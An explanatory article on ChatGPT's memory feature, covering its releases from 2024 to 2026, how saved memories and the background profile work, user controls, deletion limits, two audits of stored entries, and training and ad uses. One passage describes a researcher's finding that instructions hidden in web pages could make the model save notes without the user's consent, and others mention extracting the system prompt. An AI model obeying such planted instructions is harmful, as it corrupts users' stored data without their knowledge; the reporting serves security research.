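# ChatGPT's memory: how it works, what users control, and the disputes over privacy and flattery

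## What ChatGPT's memory is, when it was released and how OpenAI's leaders described it

ChatGPT's memory lets OpenAI's chatbot use information about a user from one conversation in later ones. If someone mentions an avocado allergy while planning a dinner, ChatGPT may leave avocados out of a recipe weeks later without being reminded. OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024, extended it in April 2025 to draw on all of a user's past chats, and rebuilt it in June 2026 around a profile that updates itself in the background.

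ChatGPT needs a memory feature because the language model that writes its replies retains nothing between chats. Training sets the model's internal numbers, and talking to it does not change them. For each reply, the model works from its *context*, which is all the text it receives at that moment, including text the user does not see. The context includes earlier messages in the same chat, so the model can refer back to them. A new chat starts without them. To carry information over, software around the model has to save some text from or about old chats and add it to the context of the new one. The software can put this text in the *system prompt*, the instructions and background text that come before the user's first message.

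Toner's *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* lists several ways developers can give a chatbot memory, including larger context windows, which let a model take in more text at once, stored or summarized transcripts of chats, and facts extracted from what the user has said. A larger window helps only within a single conversation. The other two methods carry information between conversations, and ChatGPT has used versions of both.

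OpenAI has names for the different parts of ChatGPT's memory. *Saved memories*, which date from 2024, are short notes about the user, who can view them and delete them one by one. *Reference chat history*, a setting introduced in April 2025, lets ChatGPT use information from past conversations. *Dreaming* is the background process that builds and updates a profile of the user from many chats. The *memory summary*, introduced in June 2026, is a page that gives a high-level, incomplete view of what ChatGPT remembers. Two other features are easy to confuse with memory. *Custom instructions* are directions that users write about themselves and how ChatGPT should respond, and a *temporary chat* does not create or update memories. Memory and custom instructions both serve *personalization*, which means changing a response according to what the system holds about the user. One fear is that personalization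 increases *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice.

### The releases

OpenAI offers ChatGPT in tiers, which got memory at different times and in different strengths. Individuals can use the Free plan or pay for Go, Plus or Pro, while organizations buy Team, Enterprise or Edu.

OpenAI first announced the feature on 13 February 2024 in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which described a test with "a small portion" of Free and Plus users. Fortune (2024) reported that the test would include hundreds of thousands of people. Users could tell ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who owns a neighbourhood coffee shop wants help with a social media post. In another, a user has a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat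 for the birthday card. OpenAI also promised that GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT that users can build, would each have a separate memory, so people might have to repeat to a GPT what they had already told ChatGPT.

OpenAI announced a test of memory in February 2024, which some accounts treat as the launch, and said a broader release would come later. In April it opened the feature to all Plus subscribers outside Europe and South Korea. *Dreaming*, the OpenAI post that introduced the 2026 system, dates the launch to April 2024 and does not mention February. It gives no reason, but OpenAI is probably counting from the broader release.

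By 5 September 2024 the Free, Team and Enterprise plans had memory too. With that update OpenAI also began telling users when ChatGPT had changed its notes, a response to feedback from the test.

The larger change came on 10 April 2025. Until then, ChatGPT had carried over only saved memories, which it usually recorded only on a strong cue, such as an explicit request to remember a trip. From April it could also draw on the rest of the user's past conversations. Pro subscribers received this first and Plus subscribers next, and OpenAI said that Team, Enterprise and Edu users would follow within weeks. The company initially excluded the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The announcement called the new source of information "chat history". OpenAI did not describe the update as the first version of dreaming until its 2026 post.

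Free users got a lighter version from 3 June 2025. It drew on their recent conversations to provide what OpenAI called short-term continuity, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept the version with a longer-term understanding of the user.

OpenAI began rolling out the present memory architecture on 4 June 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reported that day in the Engadget article *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. Plus and Pro users in the United States got it that day, and OpenAI promised it to other countries and to Free and Go users over the following weeks. The new system is mainly meant to fix outdated memories. Previously, a saved memory that someone was going to Singapore in July stayed unchanged after July, so ChatGPT might keep recommending restaurants there after the person had gone home. The background process is now supposed to revise the memory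 once the trip is over.

The 2026 post also helps to explain why paying users had the fuller version for so long. Dreaming takes computing power for every user it covers, and OpenAI wrote that it could only now offer Free users a version that was good enough and practical to run at scale, after cutting the computation needed to serve them roughly fivefold. It also increased memory capacity for Plus and Pro at the same time, so the tiers remained unequal after Free users got dreaming.

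### What the leaders said memory was for

OpenAI's first description of memory's purpose was modest, saying in February 2024 that it "saves you from having to repeat information". On the day of the April 2025 update, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the update pointed towards "ai systems that get to know you over your life". Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, compares the two statements and argues that the companies first proposed to remember information and later proposed to know a person. The notice that ChatGPT showed its users on the day of the update falls somewhere between the two, with a promise of less repetition followed by a question about whether they wanted to change what ChatGPT "knows about you".

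Six days before Altman's post, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had described memory in similar terms, writing that Microsoft's assistant Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". Altman went a little further in May 2025 on a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia, saying "your life just keeps appending", as if a life were a document that only gets longer.

Gaertner concedes that marketing copy does not reveal how a system works, and the contrast with 2024 is perhaps too sharp. The first announcement already included the toddler and the jellyfish, so OpenAI had family life in mind from the beginning. Still, the ambition grew in breadth and duration, from a list of notes that saves someone some typing to the decades-long acquaintance Altman was plainly describing.

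Christina Wadsworth Kaplan and Samir Ahmed, who led OpenAI's work on memory and personalization, gave the fullest explanation of the feature, though both joined after it already existed. On the Limitless Podcast in autumn 2025, Ahmed compared the ChatGPT of 2022 to an assistant in a room who answers a visitor's question well but has no idea who the visitor is when they return. By 2024 the assistant had a notebook, wrote some things down and searched through it when the visitor came back. Ahmed likened this to *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Kaplan said the April 2025 update was an attempt to turn the assistant into "a real person that remembers you" and can pick up a conversation where it stopped.

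The notebook comparison fits saved memories well, since they are written notes. The comparison to a person who remembers is better understood as describing how the product should feel. After April 2025 the model still started every chat with only the text in its context, but the system could choose that text from far more of the user's past. Saved memories also remained in use. OpenAI admitted in 2026 that dreaming had never been sufficient on its own during its first year and had supplemented saved memories. Ahmed said on the podcast that ChatGPT's memory was nowhere near as good as a human's, particularly at catching the gist of things.

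Users seem to have noticed the update, although it changed almost nothing visible in the app apart from the notice. The notice led them into a chat where ChatGPT described them from their past conversations. Kaplan told the Limitless Podcast that users responded to that description more strongly than the team had expected. Ahmed added that the effect was a "slow burn" for some users, who realized over weeks that the replies had shifted. These are impressions from the people who built the feature, and neither gave figures.

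Kaplan's best-known example is about vaccinations. Before a trip in July 2025, Kaplan asked a nurse which ones to get. The nurse named four, while ChatGPT named five. The nurse had looked only at Kaplan's vaccination records. Kaplan had earlier uploaded both those records and laboratory results to ChatGPT, and one result showed low immunity to varicella, the virus that causes chickenpox. Kaplan told the same story to Axios, whose article *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* reports that the nurse agreed the fifth was a good idea.

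This is a single case, told by someone whose job was to build the product. It does not show how often such advice is right, but it does show what kind of benefit OpenAI had in mind. The fifth vaccination depended on having an old test result at hand when the question came up, not on any medical insight the nurse lacked, and no nurse reads every document a patient has ever received.

In its original announcement in February 2024, OpenAI gave health details as an example of sensitive information that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering unless the user explicitly asked. Kaplan chose to upload the records, so the story does not contradict that policy, but it uses health to show a benefit of memory, whereas the announcement had used it as an example of a risk. Kaplan acknowledged on the podcast that this was a very sensitive use of personal data.

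Memory had also changed Kaplan's own habits. Kaplan would once have just asked for a fish restaurant for the evening, but now also mentioned being pescatarian, expecting that to be useful later. A system like this gets better as people tell it more, and seeing it improve gives them a reason to keep telling it more. OpenAI had similarly said in its April 2025 update that ChatGPT becomes more useful the more someone uses it.

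In a podcast episode that OpenAI (2025) released on 1 July, Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, said that the company had set out to build a "super assistant" before it really knew what that meant, and that memory had long been part of the idea. Turley argued that even a capable person is not much use on the first day of a job, and that memory begins to solve that problem for software. Turley expected ChatGPT, or something like it, to become people's most valuable account within a year or two because it would know so much about them, and said this was why the company had put temporary chat on the home screen. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that memory was among the features people outside OpenAI requested most, and one they said they would pay more for. Chen also compared it to a relationship between people, which grows richer as one side learns more about the other.

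It was less settled how far such an assistant should stand in for its user. One of the podcast's hosts suggested the word "representative", which Kaplan liked because it implied something on the user's side. Kaplan rejected an idea from an earlier episode, that ChatGPT might become a digital clone of the user. Kaplan also saw the product as one for private life, telling Axios, "We built this for consumers". OpenAI was still working out how to add more memory to the Enterprise plan. The 2024 announcement had focused more on office work, with examples about programming languages and monthly business reviews.

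OpenAI made the super assistant more concrete in September 2025 with Pulse, a feature that prepares a set of updates for the user once a day without being asked. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* describes a move from answering questions to acting on the user's behalf by combining memory, conversation and connected apps. It also warns that Pulse may offer tips for a project the user has already finished, which seems to be the same problem with outdated information that the 2026 architecture is meant to fix.

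Fidji Simo argued for memory on social grounds. Simo was OpenAI's chief executive of applications until deciding in 2026 to step down and become an adviser, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo wrote that rich people have always had assistants who understand their preferences and anticipate their needs, while the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. Software that knew a person's goals, Simo argued, could give everyone that kind of help. Simo's *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* adds that ChatGPT's users, by then more than 800 million, experience it in such different ways that no single manner can suit them all, and that the product should "feel like yours".

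The argument about access, though attractive, describes a hope for the future. Pulse began as a preview for Pro subscribers, with Plus subscribers to get it next and everyone else "over time". Free users had to wait until 2026 for a version of dreaming.

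## How ChatGPT chooses what to remember and uses it in a new chat

Every version of ChatGPT's memory adds text about the user's past to the context of a new chat, but the versions differ in how they choose that text. At first, the model wrote notes while talking to the user. Later, a background process gradually took over more of the work.

### Saved memories

A language model only produces text, but developers can connect it to *tools*, programs that run when the model writes a message in a set form. For saved memories, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a tool named "bio". In the system prompt, OpenAI instructed the model to write whatever it chose to save in a message addressed to bio, and stated that the information would appear in future conversations. The programmer Simon Willison published this instruction on 14 February 2024, a day after OpenAI announced the feature. He obtained it by asking ChatGPT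 to show everything from the words "You are ChatGPT" onwards.

When a user asks ChatGPT to remember a trip to Singapore in July, the model calls the bio tool and writes a short note, which the software stores. At the start of each later chat, the software copies the notes into a part of the system prompt headed "Model Set Context". Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a May 2025 investigation by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, gives examples of these dated notes, including one that the user likes ice cream and cookies and another that the user lives in Seattle. The model receives the notes before the user's first message, whether or not they are relevant to it.

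The model itself chooses what to save during a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company relies on training to keep the model from saving sensitive details unless the user asks. Such training makes the model less likely to save these details but does not rule it out.

The model usually saved a note only after a strong cue, so it missed much of what people mentioned in passing. Its notes also went out of date, and some conflicted. Thurrott quotes an OpenAI FAQ in which one memory records that the user is training for a marathon and another records that the same user has a sprained ankle. Both could have been true when the model wrote them, but the design relied on users to fix outdated or conflicting notes. OpenAI also kept the notes separate from the chats they came from, so when a note is unclear, the model does not automatically get the conversation that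 would explain it.

Rehberger also found that an attacker could make the model call bio without the user's consent. The attacker would hide instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page, a technique called *indirect prompt injection*. The resulting note would then appear in the user's later chats like any other.

A long list of notes also takes up space, and ChatGPT now ranks them. According to *ChatGPT这个“做梦”功能，我希望所有AI都来抄* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, the system keeps the more relevant notes in the foreground and moves others to the background. It considers how recent a memory is and how often the user talks about the subject. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* cites the same two factors from OpenAI's FAQ. Neither is a perfect guide to importance, since a user may mention a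 television series far more often than an allergy.

### Chat history

OpenAI has confirmed the outline of the 2025 design. It explains in *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* that relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones", much like custom instructions. This information does not include every detail, and it can change as ChatGPT updates what it treats as helpful. In 2026 OpenAI added that the first version of dreaming had compiled this information.

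Information about the added text comes mainly from people who asked the model to show it to them. Rehberger asked o3, an OpenAI model, for an overview of its system prompt, then had it list the sections one by one and checked the results on a second account. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, got a similar text with a prompt that another user, Wyatt Walls, had shared. Besides the saved memories, the system prompt seemed to contain five sections about the user.

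| Section heading | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Assistant Response Preferences | Notes on how the user likes ChatGPT to answer. Rehberger's main account had 15, including one about a liking for structured formats |
| Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights | Short paragraphs about subjects the user had returned to over months or years |
| Helpful User Insights | Facts such as the user's name, home town, profession and hobbies |
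| Recent Conversation Content | About 40 of the latest chats, each with a time, a title of a few words and everything the user had typed, but none of ChatGPT's replies |
| User Interaction Metadata | Usage statistics and technical details, such as the age of the account, the device, the local hour and the average length of a message |

The list of recent chats was nearly a transcript of the user's messages, while the topic highlights summarized much older material. On a second account that Rehberger had hardly used until a few weeks earlier, the user insights section contained only "Nothing yet". Rehberger thought OpenAI updated this material from time to time, rather than the system looking it up while writing a reply.

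Some of the usage statistics were odd. Willison's profile classed 25% of the last 121 messages as "good interaction quality" and 7% as bad, without explaining what made an interaction good. It also listed two active days within the last one day, which is impossible. Rehberger noticed labels for the subject of each chat and inferred that OpenAI runs a simple classifier over all chats.

A model's account of its own system prompt may not be reliable. The two investigations are also not fully independent, because the prompt Willison used already named four of the headings, and a model may invent material to fit a heading. The contents of the profile are better evidence, because they included a detail that a model would be unlikely to guess without access to his old chats. The profile mentioned carbon footprint calculations for orchestras, and Willison had used ChatGPT to compare the emissions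 from training a language model with those from sending a symphony orchestra on tour.

Still, the model made mistakes when it printed the text. Rehberger saw it move details from lower sections into the list of saved memories, and one overview mentioned three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. That overview also counted 12 user insights, but Rehberger gives 14 when describing the section. It is fairly safe to conclude that ChatGPT received a summary of past chats along with recent messages from the user, but the exact wording, number of entries and update schedule are much less certain.

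Both investigators had first expected ChatGPT to search old conversations for passages relevant to the user's question. Rehberger tested this three times by asking about specific subjects from single chats about a year earlier, and ChatGPT recalled none of the chats. The 2025 design was limited in this way because a summary can preserve a long-standing interest in databases but will probably leave out a subject that came up once.

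OpenAI has since added such a search. In a January 2026 release note quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*, OpenAI said ChatGPT could "more reliably find specific details" from past chats and would show the chats it had used. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT gains full chat history search for Plus and Pro users* reports that Tibor Blaho, an outside observer, identified the search tool and found that it could search as far back as the account's creation. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for relevant context only when this is likely to improve a response.

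### The Half Moon Bay sign and project-only memory

Shortly after the April 2025 update, Willison gave ChatGPT a photograph of a dog, Cleo, sitting on gravel and asked it to "Dress this dog in a pelican costume". ChatGPT put Cleo in a good pelican costume, but it also added the sea, a pelican flying past and a large blue sign reading "Half Moon Bay", none of which Willison had asked for.

When Willison asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it suited the gravel, plants and mural in the original photograph, and that he had previously mentioned being in Half Moon Bay. This reply is weak evidence on its own, because models can give plausible but false explanations of their own actions. But the profile Willison later extracted also placed him in Half Moon Bay, California, and described him as a birdwatcher especially fond of pelicans, so memory is the likely source of the place name. When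 Willison told ChatGPT to remove the sign, the background of the new picture was much closer to the photograph.

Willison used the unwanted sign, harmless in itself, to make a more general objection. He argued that skilled users of language models get what they want by controlling the context, the text that the model sees. Saved memories had left them this control, since they could read the notes and delete the unhelpful ones. The 2025 profile added pages of text that they had not chosen and could not easily see. Willison often makes silly requests of these models, such as ones involving dogs in pelican costumes, and did not want those requests to affect serious work.

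The profile also spoiled an experiment. Willison wanted to test whether o3 could tell where a photograph was taken from the picture alone, and gave it an ambiguous view of the local neighbourhood. But the model could tell from earlier chats that Willison was in Half Moon Bay, so Willison had to start the test again. Rehberger raised the related problem that two people can give ChatGPT the same prompt and get different results because their chat histories differ. Anyone who reads about strange behaviour in ChatGPT may be unable to reproduce it, and may blame the model for something that came from one person's profile.

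Willison was a little reassured after reading the whole profile, because one conversation with a pretend Russian walrus did not dominate it and the model had chosen quite well what to keep. But an objection about control still applies when the summary is good, since accurate details, such as Willison living among pelicans, can be irrelevant to the task.

Willison proposed keeping the feature but confining it to *projects*, groups of chats that share instructions and files. Someone could then learn woodworking from a chatbot playing an expert pangolin, with each lesson building on the last, without the pangolin appearing in unrelated chats. Rehberger also suggested isolated projects, or separate profiles for one user.

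OpenAI released project-only memory on 22 August 2025, first on the website and in the Windows app, with the mobile and macOS apps to follow. A chat in a project that uses it can draw on other chats in the same project but not on the user's saved memories from outside, and nothing from the project carries over into chats elsewhere. Willison welcomed the feature in *ChatGPT release notes* as "exactly what I described back in May".

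The feature addresses the complaint about leakage better than the one about control. Users can decide which chats belong together, but the system still chooses what to take from them. Users also have to plan ahead, because OpenAI offers the setting when they create a project. To keep Half Moon Bay out of the dog's portrait, Willison would have had to open a separate project before asking for a pelican costume.

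### The system introduced in June 2026

According to OpenAI's help page, the new version of dreaming can draw on saved memories, custom instructions, files the user has stored in ChatGPT and content from connected apps such as Gmail, in addition to past chats, depending on the plan and region. 爱范儿 reports that Free and Go users get only past chats, saved memories and custom instructions, and that files and Gmail are unavailable as sources in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

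The background process builds a profile from this material and keeps revising it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the profile as continuous prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, rather than a list of separate facts. The memory summary does look like this, but OpenAI describes that page as a summary of the memories that dreaming produces, so the stored text may well have a different form.

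The main improvement is that the system updates memories as time passes, so a memory of an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". In OpenAI's demonstration, a user back home in California asks for a takeaway that is still open tonight. With an outdated memory, ChatGPT assumes the user is still in Singapore, says it is 5:19 on Sunday morning there, and recommends McDonald's delivery. With the new system, it recognizes that the user is in California, where it is Saturday evening, and suggests a local tavern.

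When a user starts a chat, ChatGPT determines which available information is relevant. It may use that information before answering, for example by adding a dietary preference to a web search for restaurants. The results then reflect that preference even if the reply never mentions it.

Automatic revision works well for facts that change, but less well for fixed instructions. In the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user called the change "really disruptive" because saved memories had served as "a lightweight configuration layer", a set of standing instructions. Someone who relies on an exact instruction does not want a background process to paraphrase it or give it less weight over time. OpenAI still lets some users switch back to the older list, and its help pages still recommend saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always take into account.

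### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI compared the three designs on factual recall, following preferences and staying current, and published the success rates as charts. The Decoder, 爱范儿 and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* give figures from the charts, which agree where they overlap. Only 爱范儿 gives the 2024 score for staying current.

| Test | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories with the first dreaming | 2026: the new dreaming |
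|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The recall test gives the model a request it can answer well only if it knows something about the user, and rewards it for using the right fact correctly. In OpenAI's example, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for automatic flash control. Without memory, ChatGPT offers a general checklist and leaves the photographer to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names a trigger that fits the photographer's camera housing and one of the two kinds of flash, and warns that a single trigger probably won't work with both.

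The preference test checks whether a vegetarian who asks for help with meals gets vegetarian suggestions without repeating the requirement. The third test uses requests whose right answer changes over time. Saved memories did very badly on it, even though the notes Rehberger saw were dated. In principle, a model could compare a note's date with today's and infer that July was over, but the score suggests that it seldom did.

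These are large improvements on problems that users had. The new system still failed about one in six recall tasks, a quarter of the tasks about time, and more than a quarter of those about preferences. OpenAI does not state how many tasks it used or whether the same language model wrote the answers for all three designs. If it used newer models for the later designs, some of the gain may come from those models rather than from better memory.

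A bigger gap is that OpenAI describes no test of whether ChatGPT leaves out a memory when it does not belong. A system that put Half Moon Bay into every picture could still score well on remembering where Willison lives. The preference test rewards ChatGPT for following a known taste, not for noticing when someone might want a change. In OpenAI's example of a personalized trip to Singapore, ChatGPT lists hawker centres, the city's famous open-air food halls, last of five suggestions because the traveller dislikes cramped seating. That may be good advice, or the traveller might have accepted a crowded table for one lunch.

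The test of staying current is also limited, because the passing of a date doesn't show that a planned event took place. If the user cancelled the July trip to Singapore and never told ChatGPT, a system that turns plans into past events could wrongly record that the user went. OpenAI gives no figure for errors of this kind.

OpenAI published scores only for the versions that Plus and Pro subscribers use, not for the Free version. It also has not explained how it cut computation fivefold for Free users. It could be running the same process more efficiently or doing less processing for each person.

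## What users can see, switch off and delete, and where the data goes

Users have to notice and correct any mistakes ChatGPT's background process makes. According to OpenAI's help page as of October 2026, the tools for doing this are in the settings, under Personalization and then Memory, and vary by plan, region and device. Parents can manage some of them for a linked teenager's account, and administrators can do the same for a workplace.

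### The settings, the memory summary and Sources

On accounts that still show them separately, the two main switches are Reference saved memories and Reference chat history. Turning off saved memories also turns off chat history, but a user can turn off chat history alone and keep the saved memories. When they do, OpenAI schedules the information it has derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but the chats themselves stay in the account. If the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may derive much of the same information from those chats again.

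In the memory summary, users can type a correction, add information about themselves, or tell ChatGPT which subjects to bring up and when. OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the page, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. OpenAI does not explain what makes a detail unsuitable. Users who don't find an embarrassing detail in the summary cannot conclude that ChatGPT has forgotten it. They can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but Rehberger's tests showed that a model can misreport its own context. The older list of saved memories was easier to check, and a reply in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* argued for keeping the two separate for transparency and control.

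A feature called Sources appears under some replies and lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files or emails that contributed to the answer. Users can open an item, mark it as irrelevant or, in some cases, delete it. Sources might have helped Willison work out where the Half Moon Bay sign came from, but it may not show everything that shaped a reply, so an empty list would not have ruled memory out. ChatGPT also leaves Sources out of conversations that users share by link, which protects their privacy but prevents recipients from seeing which personal details influenced the answer.

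The "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a subject but deletes nothing. OpenAI's post on dreaming gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of an instruction that memory should follow. After that instruction, ChatGPT may mention Stan less, but every chat about Stan remains. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the remembered information shown in the summary and switches memory off, but it also leaves past chats in place. OpenAI does not say what happens to remembered details that the summary had left out.

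Even with memory off, OpenAI can use earlier conversations for "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations", which it treats as separate from personalization. This is defensible, since a message that looks harmless alone can be alarming after an earlier one. But the help page does not define a high-risk situation, and users cannot switch these uses off.

### Deleting one fact

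Suppose a user is quietly looking for a new job. They have discussed the search with ChatGPT, stored a CV in the Library, where ChatGPT keeps files, and connected a Gmail account that contains messages from recruiters. ChatGPT may now have information about the job search from several places, and the user has to deal with each of them.

| Where the fact is | How to remove it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
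| Saved memory | Delete the note in settings or ask ChatGPT to forget it | Mentions in past chats, and a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days |
| Memory summary | Delete the item | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Original chat, even if archived | Delete the chat | Any saved memory made from it |
| CV in the Library | Delete the file | Chats that discussed it |
| Recruiter's email | Disconnect Gmail | The email itself, and past chats that used it |

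OpenAI tells users who want ChatGPT to forget something to delete both the saved memory and the chat it came from. Deleting the chat doesn't remove the saved memory, as OpenAI also warned in 2024, when users had fewer places to check. If the chat remains, ChatGPT may draw on it again. OpenAI says the changes can take time to spread through its systems, and that it may keep logs of deleted memories for safety and debugging.

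A deleted chat disappears from the user's account at once. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, but can keep it longer for security or legal reasons. The schedule also does not cover chats that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

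ChatGPT's temporary chats can now use existing memories if the user chooses Personalized rather than Unpersonalized before starting. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says users cannot change this choice once the conversation has begun. When OpenAI announced memory in February 2024, it recommended temporary chats to anyone who wanted a conversation without it, and wrote that they "won't use memory". Notebookcheck traced the change to release notes from late August 2026. The notes listed only the Plus, Pro and Business plans, but a free account in Germany showed the same menu on 29 August.

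OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, another help page from October 2026, still recommends temporary chat for talking to ChatGPT "without using or updating memory", which is now true only of the unpersonalized kind. Anyone repeating Willison's photograph test would have to choose that kind first. Both kinds still create no memories and are not used to train models, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular one and memory can draw on it.

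OpenAI has also changed what it tells users about sensitive information. Its 2024 announcement described steps to keep ChatGPT from saving such details unprompted. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar assurance in OpenAI's memory FAQ on 23 January 2026. On the October page, OpenAI instead warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it, and advises people to review their settings and Sources or use an unpersonalized temporary chat.

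These statements are compatible, since OpenAI may still train ChatGPT to avoid saving such details. But in the earlier statement OpenAI described its own precaution, while in the current one it asks users to take theirs. Keeping such details out of memory has probably also become harder, because dreaming picks up details that arise naturally in conversation.

OpenAI turns the new memory system off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, though administrators can make it available. OpenAI's contract with these customers for handling patient data does not cover the feature, so OpenAI tells them not to enter protected health information when using it.

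### Two audits of saved memories

Two audits give some idea of what ChatGPT had been saving. Both used chat records that users had obtained from OpenAI and donated. They examined the notes the model wrote with the bio tool, not the profile that dreaming builds.

Dash and colleagues studied 80 regular users recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe. The researchers searched the records for successful calls to bio and found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 users.

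To see whether the user or ChatGPT had initiated each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message that asked for a change to memory. ChatGPT had written the other 96% without a detectable request. This search would miss an instruction such as "from now on, answer in French", and the search terms given in the paper are English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The true share of requests may well be higher than 4%, but it would have to be many times higher for users to have requested most of their saved memories.

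The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the entries. It found that 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% fell into the law's *special categories*, which include health, religion and political opinions. Among participants, 54% had at least one such special-category entry, and 35% had a saved memory about their health. Few entries followed a request, so these findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurances. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries.

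GPT-4o also found psychological content, defined as any mention of a mental state, in 52% of the entries. Much of this was less intrusive than it sounds, because nearly three-quarters of these entries recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences. Others were more intimate, such as a note that the user feared failure, particularly in big career decisions.

Users had stated some of this themselves. GPT-4o classified 77% of all entries as stating or paraphrasing what the user had written, and another 14% as following logically from it. The remaining 9% had weak support or none, though some of these may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana.

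The same team built a tool that rewords prompts to reveal less about the person. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. In a small test on about 36 prompts, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the rewritten versions as more private, and human annotators found that around nine in ten kept their usefulness. People can also reword their own questions this way without the tool.

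Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* examined a larger and more international collection of 12,112 entries from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. GPT-5 labelled about 65% of the entries mundane, meaning they contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. It labelled only 84 entries, or 0.7%, highly sensitive, a category that included mental health crises, domestic violence and immigration status. Two entries contained login credentials, one a database password from a student's homework and the other an access token for an analytics account.

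Another 5.8% of the entries identified people other than the user. More than a quarter of users had at least one such entry, with details like children's names and ages or an ex-partner's behaviour. Ordinary notes can also identify someone when combined. In Garimella's example, the notes describe a senior data engineer in Berlin with a named employer and a pregnant wife called Maria. A stranger could probably find this engineer with two searches on LinkedIn. Among the 577 people with at least three notes, the audit put 83% at medium risk of identification and 2.3% at high risk.

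Garimella calls the audit a first pass. It took a few hours, cost less than $10 and may contain errors. Garimella spot-checked the results but does not report how often GPT-5 and human readers agreed.

Only 0.6% of Garimella's entries showed any sign that the user had explicitly requested them. This figure is probably too low. It is unclear from the audit whether GPT-5 saw the user's message or only the stored note, and a note that someone is going to Singapore in July can look the same whether or not they asked ChatGPT to save it. Dash and colleagues' estimate of 4% is better because they checked the messages.

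Either figure conflicts with another OpenAI help page, where OpenAI describes saved memories as details that users "have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". The audits are easier to reconcile with the company's 2026 statement that saving relied on strong cues. Dash and colleagues counted 22,971 messages in the conversations that produced at least one memory, and about 9% of those messages led to an entry. ChatGPT did not save most of what people typed, as OpenAI says, but when it did save something, it was rarely because of an explicit request.

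### Training and advertising

OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. This setting is under Data controls, separate from the memory switches, so someone who wants neither memory nor training has to turn off both. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces.

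*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) explains why memory and training need separate treatment. An application usually keeps memories in searchable storage, so a company can find a particular note and correct or delete it. Training changes the model's internal numbers, which are much harder to inspect. A user who may later want to delete something therefore has good reason to choose the training setting early.

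People may also read chats. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI pays contractors to do this. The article also cites a 2025 ruling by the European Union's highest court that the company collecting users' data must inform them.

ChatGPT can use memories and recent chats to select ads for users who have personalized ads and memory switched on. OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February 2026 for adults on the Free and Go plans in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August. Advertisers do not see the chats or memories and receive only totals, such as the number of views or clicks. OpenAI also says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

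Users can turn off ad personalization altogether, or turn off only the use of past chats and memory for ads. Memory may still influence ads under the second option, because OpenAI lists the current chat, "including personalized model responses", among the signals for personalized ads. For example, if ChatGPT remembers that someone is vegetarian and suggests a lentil recipe, the recipe could presumably affect the ad below it. When users delete their ads data, OpenAI may take up to 30 days to remove it from its servers.

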